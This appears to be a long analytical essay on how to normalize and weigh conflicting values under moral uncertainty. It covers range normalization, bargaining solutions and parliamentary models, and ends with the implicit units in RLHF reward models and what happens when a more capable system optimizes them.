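Weights should change over time when the principals disagree about facts. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob, who is 90% sure that it is green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. An even split gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. In effect, the robot multiplies each person's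 weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights, a red cake leaves Alice with nine times Bob's weight. Two people who disagreed about how much humanity could one day achieve might likewise agree to favour whoever turned out to be right. This rewards accurate prediction, but it is no reason to change anyone's weight merely because their best achievable outcome has grown or shrunk.

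### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

News about the universe can change achievable outcomes as much as a change in someone's powers can. In 2014, Dai noted that people had once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but that the best guess had since become about 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagined two people in the earlier period. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only 10¹²⁰ operations or at least 3^^^3, a number far too large to write out in digits.

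They can make a deal. If the universe is the smaller one, Tom gives Eve his entire $1 million. If it is the larger one, Eve gives Tom $100,000. In dollars, Tom expects to lose $450,000. But he wants money to improve the chances of a good long-term future, so he should accept as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the larger universe as in the smaller one. Eve expects to gain $450,000, and a dollar buys her the same comforts in either universe.

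Dai then applied the deal to one person's moral uncertainty, using a model that Bostrom and Ord had proposed. Newberry and Ord (2021) later set out the model in full in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord suggest that the option with the most votes should win, but that the delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions.

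Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates count only human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other sixty strongly oppose it, and ten of those object almost as strongly to the clams. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win. The delegates never have to compare one theory's units with another's.

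In Dai's version, the delegates trade votes across possible universes. The total utilitarian delegates give up their votes in the smaller universe for votes in the larger one, and the other delegates gladly accept. Once the evidence points to the smaller universe, delegates who care little about astronomical numbers of future lives control the parliament. Dai still cared about those lives, and asked whether a person should act as if the delegates had made the deal. Updateless decision theory, which tells agents to follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what they now know, seems to recommend this, but Dai was unsure whether the theory was right or how it applied to humans. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) restates the argument and adds that a total utilitarian might reject it.

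Banning such trades also has a drawback. Dai pointed out in 2014 that a person who bans them will probably sometimes choose B over A even when A is at least as good according to every theory.

A commenter replied that the model had a general problem with time. If the parliament decides only the next action and votes again on each later one, it will miss trades between present and future decisions that would be better according to every theory. If it votes once, on a policy covering every situation that might arise, it can make those trades but is even harder to use. It must also plan for the person's credences to change as they learn more about ethics. The commenter suggested the policies could include a branch for each way the credences might change, weighted by its probability, and guessed that deciding everything at once was the better option.

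Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma and link it to the choice between narrow and broad normalization. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time cannot tell when a theory should concede an early decision that matters little to it in order to win a later one that matters a lot. A single session covering a whole life avoids this problem but is too complex to offer much guidance. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for decisions with well-defined options and more than trivial moral stakes. This makes the model usable, but a parliament that first meets after the size of the universe is known cannot make Tom and Eve's deal.

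Another commenter doubted that bargains were needed. A philanthropist who is unsure how large the universe is might split a budget equally between short-term and long-term causes. Learning that the universe is vast makes the long-term opportunities more valuable, which is reason enough to move money towards them. This argument holds for anyone who keeps a fixed scale, because the weighted sum then shifts in the same direction as the deal, so Dai's problem is not limited to parliaments. The commenter added that a person might be unable to honour the deal in the larger universe, since people who make huge sacrifices for a cause often become less productive over the years.

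### How far the news moves the weights

Dai later put the problem in terms of normalization, in a comment on Armstrong (2019), *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. Dai wrote that someone who normalizes while unsure how large the universe is, and then learns its size, will put almost all of their effort into total utilitarianism if the universe is larger than expected, and almost none if it is smaller.

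A calculation supports only half of this in the case of even odds. Let the size of a universe be the number of happy lives it could hold, and suppose that 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ are equally likely. The expected gap for total utilitarianism, measured from an empty universe and assuming an agent who controls everything, is

0.5 × 10¹⁰ + 0.5 × 10²⁰ ≈ 5×10¹⁹.

A value's stake is its remaining gap divided by its original scale. Every value has a stake of 1 before the size of the universe is known. If the universe turns out to be small, the stake for total utilitarianism falls to 10¹⁰/(5×10¹⁹) = 2×10⁻¹⁰. If it turns out to be large, the stake only doubles, because the large universe already accounted for almost all of the original scale.

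The stakes after the news, weighted by the original probabilities, must average 1. If the large universe had probability p before the news, its stake multiplied by p cannot exceed 1, so the stake can rise to at most 1/p, but it can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

| Prior probability of the large universe | Stake if it is small | Stake if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 2 |
| 1/10 | 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
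| 1/100 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 5×10⁹ |

How much effort a value should get depends on what effort achieves. Suppose a second value, such as keeping promises, has the same stake whatever the size of the universe, both values have equal credence, and each gains in proportion to the square root of the effort spent on it. If the stake for total utilitarianism is a times that of the second value, its best share of effort is a²/(a² + 1). That share is 50% before the news, 80% if the universe is large and practically zero if it is small. If the prior probability of a large universe were 1/100, learning that it is large would raise the share to 99.99%, so "almost all" is right when the large universe comes as a surprise.

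If effort produces constant returns for both values, all of it goes to one of them. Doubling the stake then lowers the credence above which total utilitarianism receives all the effort from one half to one third. Someone with 40% credence in it would switch from giving it nothing to giving it everything, while someone with 30% would still give it nothing. After the opposite news, total utilitarianism would receive the effort only if credence in it were more than 5 billion times credence in the other value.

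The stake for a logarithmic value changes much less. The value's gap is about 23 in the small universe and 46 in the large one, so its stake becomes 2/3 or 4/3. Relative to that stake, the stake for total utilitarianism falls to 3×10⁻¹⁰ in the small universe and rises to 1.5 in the large one.

A human-realistic reference agent doesn't always avoid the problem either. Suppose a person can secure ten happy lives for certain and also has one chance in 10¹² of determining what happens to everything else. The gap for total utilitarianism is about 10 if the universe is small and 100 million if it is large. If the two sizes are equally likely, learning which is correct either reduces total utilitarianism's stake to 2×10⁻⁷ of its earlier value or doubles it. The size of the universe would make no difference only if the person had no influence beyond the ten lives.

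Choosing an earlier date makes the fall more likely. The fundamental prior of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, which excludes all evidence about cosmology, would have to assign some probability to enormous universes. Someone who used it to calculate the range and then learned that the universe was of ordinary size would give total utilitarianism almost no weight. If the prior gave any nonzero probability to infinitely many happy lives, the expected gap would be infinite and range normalization would not work.

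### A separate scale for each possible size

Armstrong answered Dai's comment by suggesting that one could normalize separately for each possible size. Let G(x) be a utility function's gap if the universe has size x. The usual method divides the function by a single number, the expected gap:

s(u) = P(x₁)·G(x₁) + P(x₂)·G(x₂) + …

The alternative divides it by G(x₁) in a universe of size x₁, by G(x₂) in one of size x₂, and so on. Each value then has a stake of 1 whatever the universe's size, so learning the size cannot lead a person to devote nearly all or nearly none of their effort to total utilitarianism.

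Armstrong saw that this changes the expected utilities, because dividing by a different number in each case is not the same as dividing by the average of those numbers. He also noted that total utilitarianism would get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more about it.

Separate normalization can do more than shift weight between theories. It can also change how a single utility function ranks gambles, which ordinary normalization never does. Suppose the universe is equally likely to have room for 10¹⁰ or 10²⁰ happy lives. One project would fill 2% of it, but only if it is small, and another would fill 1%, but only if it is large. The first project produces an expected 10⁸ lives and the second 5×10¹⁷, so the second is 5 billion times better under total utilitarianism. Separate normalization scores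 them at 0.01 and 0.005, which ranks the first higher. This ranking applies even to someone who is certain of total utilitarianism and so has no need to normalize between theories.

Using a separate scale for each universe size also rules out Tom and Eve's deal. A dollar then counts equally for Tom's value in both universes, so giving up $1 million in one for $100,000 in the other looks like a bad trade. Yet the deal is better by both theories' standards. A person who normalizes separately gives up that benefit to avoid ignoring total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be small.

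A group may choose differently depending on whether it decides before or after it resolves some uncertainty, which economists call the timing effect. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a Pareto-optimal rule that removes this effect by satisfying a linearity condition must be utilitarian. Such a rule adds up utilities with weights that don't depend on which outcomes are achievable. Range normalization takes its weights from the achievable outcomes, so it can't always be both Pareto-optimal and linear. Setting one scale in advance allows Tom and Eve's deal, but someone who normalized after learning the size would choose differently. Using a separate scale for each size removes the timing effect but rules out the deal.

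A weaker condition is compatible with range normalization. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) starts from the four axioms that John Nash used in 1950 to derive his bargaining solution. It replaces one of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with "weak linearity" and derives the rule that maximizes the sum of the parties' proportional gains.

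## Methods that set the scale in other ways

Range normalization sets each value's weight from the best and worst outcomes that some agent could bring about, so its users must choose the agent and the date. Other methods leave out extreme outcomes or replace the weighted sum with a bargain. Most still depend on an agent's capability, though less explicitly. As before, u = x is the linear value and v = ln(1 + y) is the logarithmic one. They have equal credence unless stated otherwise, and figures without a named source are original calculations.

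### One dollar for every value

A reader who commented on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving $1 the same value under every theory. In the recipe, s(u) is then the utility that one more dollar would add under u. The reader expected this to produce saner behaviour than range normalization, whose results can depend on actions nobody will ever be able to take. A person with $50,000 would need to know only how much the next dollar would add under each of their values, not how good or bad a universe could be.

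The method gives enormous weight to value systems under which money achieves little, because their divisor is tiny. The reader suggested replacing the dollar with a small fraction of everything the person owns. The reader also doubted that the remaining cases were dangerous, since a value system under which resources achieve nothing gives no reason to spend them.

But such a theory can still settle decisions about other things. Sophie, for example, has 1% credence in the theory that forbids lying. If $5,000 saves a life under utilitarianism, her four relatives count as $20,000, and lying to the murderer has an expected gain of 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800. If a dollar spent on teaching honesty prevents a thousandth of a lie, her lie counts as $1,000 and has an expected cost of $10, so she should tell it. If a dollar prevents only a billionth, her lie counts as $1 billion and has an expected cost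 of $10 million, so she should not. For an absolutist who thinks that money can do nothing to make up for one's own lie, the method divides by zero and gives no answer.

Armstrong objected that a dollar measures only a function's slope at the person's current wealth, so two nearly identical functions can get very different weights. For example, two values might both rise by one unit per dollar, except that one is flat between $50,000 and $50,010. They never differ by more than ten units, yet for someone with exactly $50,000 the flat one has a slope of zero. The reader answered that returns to money generally diminish, especially for people who can gamble, so a function's overall shape limits its slope. In the example, an extra dollar could buy a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, which is worth 0.99 units even under the value with the flat stretch. The reader added that most real decisions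 concern small changes anyway.

A more serious problem is that the method tends to preserve whatever division of resources already exists. It sets the scale so that an extra unit of resources is worth the same to every value, given what each receives now. With equal credences and no increasing returns, moving resources from one value to another then cannot increase the weighted sum. If a person currently devotes a twentieth of a share to v, an AI system that divides all 8×10⁹ shares on this person's scale will give v a twentieth of a share. If the person devotes half a million shares to v, it will get half a million. Dai's twins, who have the same values but different powers, again get different results. The method needs no assumption about what anyone could achieve, but its results depend on present wealth instead.

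When credences differ, repeating the method can also keep reducing what a value receives. If v has a credence of 40% and currently receives 1,000 shares, the best division on the current scale gives it about 666. Measuring the slopes again reduces it further, and after 18 rounds v has nothing. This happens because each dollar becomes worth more to a logarithmic value as spending on it falls, so its divisor rises, its weight falls, and spending falls again. The reader recognized this flaw after proposing the method and called it a sign error, since they had reasoned as if making a theory better off would lower its weight. They still considered the method sane for learning what a person values, but no longer for moral uncertainty.

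### The price of control

Armstrong later showed, in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, that most of these methods measure the most utility someone would give up to gain control. As a commenter explained, giving up utility means accepting something bad outside the decision in exchange for a better result within it. In range normalization, the person takes control from a nemesis who wants the exact opposite. In mean-max normalization, they take it from a process that picks at random. In the Mutual Worth solution, they move from the default to controlling every party's decisions. In each case, the amount they would give up depends on what they could do once in control, so users of these methods still have to choose between a human-realistic and an unboundedly capable agent.

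Another commenter on that post suggested a scale based on fairly ordinary options, for example one on which the option at the 5th percentile scores 0 and the option at the 95th scores 1. This removes the effect of rare extremes. For the earlier agent, whose options are spread evenly between zero and one share except that one in a million reaches all 8×10⁹, the percentile scale gives v 0.45 of a share whether or not the enormous options exist. The method produces a human-realistic scale without anyone having to describe a human, but it has the same drawback when the agent really does have the universe to divide. The commenter also warned that people might fight over options outside the two percentiles, since nothing limits the numbers they can report for them.

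### A dictator chosen at random

Mean-max normalization compares the best policy for a value with a random one, and Armstrong came to think that "random" had no clear meaning in this comparison. Suppose a machine does A if someone types "A", does B if they type "B'", and otherwise does nothing. Random typing produces A more often than B only because A's command is shorter. A random policy also includes many actions that are not recommended under any value system being considered.

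Armstrong therefore replaced the random policy with a random dictator. Pick one value, with a probability equal to its credence, and follow the policy that is best for it. The divisor for each value is then

s(uᵢ) = E[uᵢ | best policy for uᵢ] − E[uᵢ | random dictator],

where E means expected utility. Copies of an option no longer matter, and neither do labels, because only the best policies enter the calculation. If the divisor is zero, every value's favourite policy is also best for uᵢ. Armstrong's rule in that case is to choose among the policies that are best for uᵢ and let the other values decide between them.

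The method uses the random dictator only to set the scale, so it can choose a compromise that everyone ranks second, even though, as a commenter pointed out, the dictator itself never would. Suppose ten equally probable values each rate their own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.3 and everything else at 0. The dictator gives every value an expected utility of 0.1, so all ten have the same divisor. The compromise's total is then three times that of any favourite.

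Armstrong himself identified a different problem, that popular values count twice. If one value has a credence of 9/10 and its rival 1/10, the dictator usually follows the popular value. By that value's own measure, its best policy is therefore only slightly better than the dictator's, so its divisor is small and its weight is large. The sum then multiplies that large weight by the credence of 9/10.

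Suppose u has a credence of 9/10, v has a credence of 1/10, and they compete for the same resources. The random-dictator method divides u by a tenth of its range and v by nine tenths of its range, so odds of 9 to 1 in u's favor become 81 to 1. If they divide all 8×10⁹ shares, v gets 39 million under range normalization and 4.3 million under the random-dictator method. The odds are also 81 to 1 when nine identical values, each with a credence of 1/10, compete against a single opposing value with the same credence.

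Armstrong considered using the square root of each credence instead, but noticed that this makes the result jump in some cases. With square roots in both the lottery and the sum, the ratio for one value with a credence of 9/10 returns to 9 to 1. But nine values with a credence of 1/10 each still get 81 to 1 together, however similar they are, until someone decides that they are one value.

The method also doesn't specify how powerful the dictator is. When u and v have equal credence, the dictator gives each half of its range, so both divisors are half of those used in range normalization. The resulting divisions are therefore the same, and they depend just as much on which agent sets the scale. A commenter pointed out that if people submit their own dictator policies, someone could submit one that is slightly worse for themselves and ruinous for everyone else, which would enlarge the others'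 divisors and shrink their weights. This danger is greater with an unboundedly capable dictator, which could cause far more ruin than a human one.

### Bargaining over the stock

The reader who proposed equal dollars also suggested dividing each utility function by the gap between its best policy and the policy actually chosen. This has the same sign error, because a value that is already well satisfied has a small gap, so its weight rises and it becomes even better satisfied. Dividing by the gain over a default point instead corrects the sign, because a value that has gained a lot then has a large divisor. The reader noted that the Nash bargaining solution works this way.

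Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. Each theory has a utility at the default point, written d, and the solution is the option that maximizes

(u − d(u))^p × (v − d(v))^(1−p),

where p is the credence in u. Multiplying u by 10 multiplies this product by the same amount for every option, so the theories need no common unit. Splitting one theory's credence between two identical versions of it changes nothing either, because the exponents add up, and that is an advantage over the square-root repair of the random dictator.

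One of Nash's axioms is that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it in 1975 with a monotonicity condition. Their solution gives each party the same proportion of the largest gain it could make without leaving the other worse off than at the default point.

Suppose the default is zero resources and there are T shares to divide. With equal credences, Nash's solution maximizes x·ln(1 + y), which requires (1 + y)·ln(1 + y) = x. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x/T = ln(1 + y)/ln(1 + T).

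| Method | v's part of one share | v's part of 8×10⁹ shares | u, as a percentage of its maximum (8×10⁹ shares) | v, as a percentage of its maximum (8×10⁹ shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization, scale matched to the stock | 44% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 86% |
| Nash | 45% | 4.8% | 95.2% | 87% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 46% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Both bargaining solutions adjust to the powers of the agent who is actually dividing the resources, so nobody has to choose a separate reference agent. This is an advantage over a fixed scale, which gives very poor results when it does not match the stock of resources.

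Capability that nobody will use affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky division but not Nash's. Suppose a law of nature prevents v from ever using more than a fifth of the 8×10⁹ shares. Nash's solution still gives v 4.8% of the shares, which is below the limit. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, v's share falls from 10% to 5.8%, because v's largest possible gain is smaller and fewer shares bring it to the same proportion of that gain as u. Under range normalization, v's share rises from 4.4% to 4.7%, because a smaller range gives v a larger weight.

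The results so far assume that both values get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose instead that v could keep a billion shares, an eighth of the resources, without any agreement, while u would get none. Nash's solution then gives v 44% of the total, about nine times what it gives v without this fallback, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives v 46%. The division therefore depends heavily on what each party could secure alone, which is also a matter of capability.

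When people bargain, the default, meaning what happens if they fail to agree, is at least partly a matter of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that theories bargain only metaphorically, and that no fact seems to determine their default. They list several candidates, including the worst option for each theory, the random dictator, and doing nothing. At equal credence, using the random dictator as the default barely changes the division of the universe between u and v, with Nash giving v 5.3% instead of 4.8%.

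Other defaults can let a theory that the person thinks almost certainly false determine the decision. Suppose there are two options, and a theory with 1% credence prefers the one that the 99% theory ranks lower. If the default is the worst option for each theory, Nash's solution is a lottery that selects the unlikely theory's preferred option 1% of the time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which that option is selected for certain. For example, the condition holds if the unlikely theory rates the default no worse than the 99% theory's favourite, while the 99% theory rates the default below both options by more than 99 times the difference between them. Disagreement is then so much worse than either option on the 99% theory that the solution selects the unlikely theory's option despite its 1% credence.

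### Splitting the pot

When both values are linear, a weighted sum gives everything to one of them, as earlier calculations showed, but Nash's solution, with zero as the default, gives each value a share equal to its credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss James, who has a fixed budget for charity and is unsure whether relieving human poverty does far more good than helping animals or far less. Many people in his position want to split the money, as Nash's solution recommends.

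The bargaining solution depends only on each option's expected utility under each theory, so it treats splitting the budget 60–40 as no better than tossing a weighted coin and sending the whole budget to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the coin. This counts against the bargaining model as an explanation of why people hedge. Diminishing returns in the values themselves explain it better.

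Another method divides resources before any bargaining begins. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor, J, for whom the intuitive answer is to give 60% of her earnings to global health and 40% to future generations. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a model in which imaginary agents represent the theories, receive resources in proportion to the person's credence in each theory, and then bargain.

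With equal credences, proportional shares give v half of any stock before trading. From the universe, v gets 4 billion shares and reaches 97% of its maximum, while u reaches 50%. This method doesn't require a scale for any utility function, and no one has to imagine a best or worst outcome. But a value that two shares would fully satisfy also receives 4 billion, and its agent has no use for the rest if the parties can exchange only resources. Proportional shares also give no guidance on choices that use no resources, such as whether to tell a lie.

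### Decisions taken together or one at a time

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash's solution depends on how a person groups decisions. In their example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism gives most weight to reducing extinction risk and slightly favours the killing. Common-sense morality gives most weight to not killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless.

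| Option | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, under Nash's solution she tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected score is 0 by both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 by both. Ideally, she would consider every decision of her life together, but nobody can do that, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no privileged way to choose a smaller set.

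They argue that maximizing expected choice-worthiness avoids the problem if the theories treat the issues as separable. This is true only if the scale stays the same for both decisions. If Jenny applied range normalization to each choice separately, the theories would tie on both, so narrow normalization has the same weakness as Nash's solution.

Something similar happens over time, as with the earlier example of a person who has one share to divide this year and 1,000 next year. Separate Nash bargains, with zero as the default each time, give u a total of 837.5 and v a total of 5.48. A single bargain over both years gives both more, 851.6 and 5.70. To make the single bargain, the person has to know in advance what they will control, just as they did when setting a single scale.

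Options that nobody in a group wants can also matter. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications and is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do.

| Application | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
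| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences, range normalization over the first three applications selects the disease project. Adding the rat experiment increases the range for the all-creatures theory from 10 to 70, so the theory's weight falls to a seventh of what it was and the method selects the cash transfers instead. Nash's solution switches in the same way if the default is the worst available option for each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that both methods can avoid this by taking the scale or the default only from options on the Pareto frontier. The precaution matters more as agents become more capable, since they can do many more things that no value system recommends.

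Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, mainly because of Jenny's problem and James's coin. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it gives somewhat less power to theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes. But both of their main objections are weak when parties are dividing a known stock of resources with a known fallback. In that case, the bargaining solutions serve the same purpose as a matched scale without requiring anyone to do the matching.

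### Comparing what the theories hold

Some philosophers would rather compare theories by their content than by the shape of their utility functions. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney thinks general methods of comparison have serious flaws and makes the more modest proposal that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to support comparisons within the class. Abdullah's two theories might be an example. If they differ only about which creatures count, a human headache could have the same value under both, which would fix the exchange rate between them.

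Such a comparison needs no reference agent, since neither theory's unit depends on what anyone can achieve. It also removes the limit that normalization placed on the influence of enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive, more than a billion for every human. If the suffering of one insect would count as much as that of one human, and she could help the same fraction of either population, a credence of one in a billion that insects suffer would be enough to make her work for them. Range normalization over Heiyau's options would have limited the insects' influence. When two theories have little in common, such as utilitarianism and a view that objects to lying as such, shared principles may not provide any exchange rate.

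In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) defends a constructivist account, on which comparisons between theories depend on the people who are uncertain between them. These comparisons result from an ideal deliberation about what a person ought to do given their uncertainty, and norms for forming beliefs govern that deliberation. One candidate norm is conservatism, on which people should revise their existing convictions as little as possible.

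Sophie could use her own convictions in this way. Suppose she has 1% credence in the theory that forbids lying and is sure that she should lie to save four relatives. Then 0.01 times the badness of the lie must be less than 0.99 × 4 lives, so the lie counts as less than 396 lives. If she is equally sure that she should not lie to spare a stranger a broken finger, and counts the finger as a thousandth of a life, the lie must count as more than about a tenth of a life. More examples would narrow the range. The method starts from judgments that Sophie trusts more than any theory of normalization, so it cannot produce the verdict that she must let her family die.

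Armstrong worried that people's reactions to examples are insensitive to scale. Someone might feel that saving one life matters as much as keeping a solemn promise, and that saving a billion lives matters ten times as much. The first reaction implies that the promise is worth one life, and the second implies that it is worth 100 million. Anyone who uses reactions to set the scale must decide whether to collect them from situations that people might really face or from situations of cosmic size, which is the same choice as between a human-realistic and an unboundedly capable agent. Sophie's judgments about her family seem more trustworthy than anyone's feelings about a billion lives, which favours the human-sized examples. But using those examples means setting a linear value's weight in decisions about galaxies by extrapolating from cases like the murderer at the door.

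### Leaving the choice for later

Dai preferred to keep options open rather than commit to any of these methods. The reader who proposed equal dollars took a similar view in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. They suggested a limited settlement for now, such as giving each of two theories half of the resources, and leaving most of the negotiation to people who understand the problem better. An organization whose members had different values might do the same. On this view, how well a method works in the meantime matters much more than its formal elegance.

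Waiting is worse for some values than for others. A total utilitarian who expects trillions of future lives loses almost nothing by waiting a century, but Eve, the egoist in Dai's example, will be dead by then. A settlement that keeps all resources in reserve therefore favours values that concern the far future, even though no one has decided that they should be favoured.

Because of diminishing returns, correcting this bias takes few resources. A tiny part of the total brings v to half of its maximum, so people could provide for values of that kind at once and leave almost everything else undecided. Providing for values that count suffering anywhere as bad would also require an assurance that nobody will create it before the rest is decided. However, whoever holds the undecided resources until then will have a strong fallback in any later bargain.

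Time pressure sometimes forces people to choose a method while still unsure which is right, for example when rivals are about to seize the resources or when a decision cannot be reversed. One reasonable aim is then to avoid the worst mistakes. *Very different very adequate outcomes* considers a mixture of happiness and respect for people's preferences, where q is the weight on preferences. People are happy when q is near 0, but their preferences make no difference, while near q = 1 they might be miserable even though every preference is followed. Changing q within the middle range is much less risky.

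If that is true of other values too, a group in a hurry can use rough weights, as long as they don't leave either u or v with almost nothing. A mismatched reference agent can produce weights that do. Even with no time to settle anything else, the group could avoid this by using a scale that fits the resources it is about to divide.

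## Normalization in AI systems that combine people's values

Dai's question about the reference agent concerned one step in Armstrong's 2019 program for combining one person's conflicting preferences. The program has roughly five steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Short hypothetical questions bring out those the person is not thinking about at the time.
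2. Give each preference a weight for how strongly the person holds it.
3. Group similar preferences and extend each group until it ranks all possible universes.
4. Normalize the extended preferences, multiply them by their weights and add them up.
5. Adjust the weights to respect the person's meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

Normalization immediately follows the step that extends preferences about ordinary life to whole universes. Combining several people's utility functions requires a second normalization, which the program leaves open. Armstrong suggested adding the functions on some plausible scale, perhaps after removing any wish for others to suffer. After working through a simplified agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he suspected there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

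### Preferences that only matter at scale

Armstrong illustrated the adding step with a world of a hundred people, n of whom smile. One preference is for more smiles, with utility 2n − 100. The other is against nearly everyone smiling, because that would be creepy. Its utility is 2 × min(94 − n, 0), which is zero up to 94 smiles and falls after that. With mean-max normalization and equal weights, the best world has 94 smiles. This remains the best number as long as the second preference's weight is more than about 0.4% of the first's.

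These results assume an agent who can produce any number of smiles from 0 to 100. (Calculations from here on are original unless a source is named.) Suppose instead that the scale covers only what one person could do, such as moving the number between 40 and 60. The second preference is indifferent among these options, so its gap is zero and it drops out. This is harmless while that person is the one acting, but an AI system that used the same weights and could reach everyone would make all hundred people smile. Some people's dislike of a world in which everyone thinks alike may have the same form, because nobody acting alone could bring about such a world.

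A scale that covers everything the AI system can do also limits the damage from mistakes. A commenter on Armstrong's work imagined a thousand weak preferences, one of which was defined wrongly and has an unforeseen maximum of 1,000,000 in a world of paperclips. Suppose the other 999 run from 0 to 1 and all the preferences have equal weight. If the scale covers only ordinary worlds, where the faulty preference also runs from 0 to 1, the paperclip world scores 1,000,000 on that preference, which is more than the other 999 could add up to. If the scale includes the paperclip world, the faulty preference can add at most 1 to the total.

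Armstrong thought a soft minimum, which gives most influence to whichever value is least satisfied, would be better than a sum. The reference agent still matters, as a plain minimum shows. Suppose again that an AI system divides 8×10⁹ shares between the linear value u = x and the logarithmic value v = ln(1 + y), with equal weights. On the human-realistic scale, v cannot exceed 22.8/0.693 = 32.9, so the system maximizes the minimum by giving u about 32.9 shares and v the rest. When the system adds the values on that scale, v gets 0.44 of a share. Replacing the sum with a minimum therefore reverses which value gains from the mismatch.

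### The unit in a learned reward model

Developers of language models usually learn what people want from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model produce outputs with high predicted reward. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula,

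P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better output 73% of the time. A difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 4.6 means 99%.

Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, but doubling every reward does. Unlike an ordinary utility function, the reward therefore has a unit, which comes from how noisy people's choices are. If someone's utility is u and their choices have reliability β, then r = β·u. A developer can infer only this product from the choices, so someone who cares twice as much looks the same as someone who chooses twice as reliably. Suppose one rater picks answer A over answer B 99% of the time, and another picks B over A 73% of the time. If a developer fitted a separate reward model to each rater and added the rewards, the first rater's preference would count 4.6 times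 as much as the second's, even if the first rater was only paying closer attention.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied methods of aggregating expected-utility preferences all amount to utilitarian sums and differ only in their implicit choice of unit. A sum of Bradley–Terry rewards uses the noise in each person's choices as the unit. That noise is easy to measure, but it is hard to see why a person's consistency should determine how much their values count.

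In practice, developers usually fit one model to everyone's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user". *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that fitting one reward to people who disagree is itself a way of aggregating their values. This method can go wrong even when people agree, since an optimally trained linear reward may rank b above a although everyone chose a over b. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the system follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

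### A more capable optimizer

The Bradley–Terry unit would create the same mismatch as a human-realistic scale if a much more capable system optimized the learned rewards. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

1. Raters compare outputs that present systems can produce, such as answers, summaries and plans, and these choices set the size of each value's reward.
2. The reward model has to extend each value's curve to outcomes far larger than any that the raters compared. Assume that it does so correctly.
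3. A system that maximizes the sum of these rewards then divides resources as it would on a human-realistic scale, with a small fixed amount for a logarithmic value and the rest for a linear one.

For example, suppose raters choose one share over nothing 99% of the time under both u and v. Both rewards are then 4.6 higher for one share than for nothing, and a system dividing 8×10⁹ shares gives v 0.44 of a share, the same as under human-realistic range normalization. If raters choose the share 99% of the time under v but only 73% of the time under u, v gets 5.6 shares. This difference in noise matters, but its effect is tiny compared with the effect of moving to the unbounded scale, where v would get 351 million shares.

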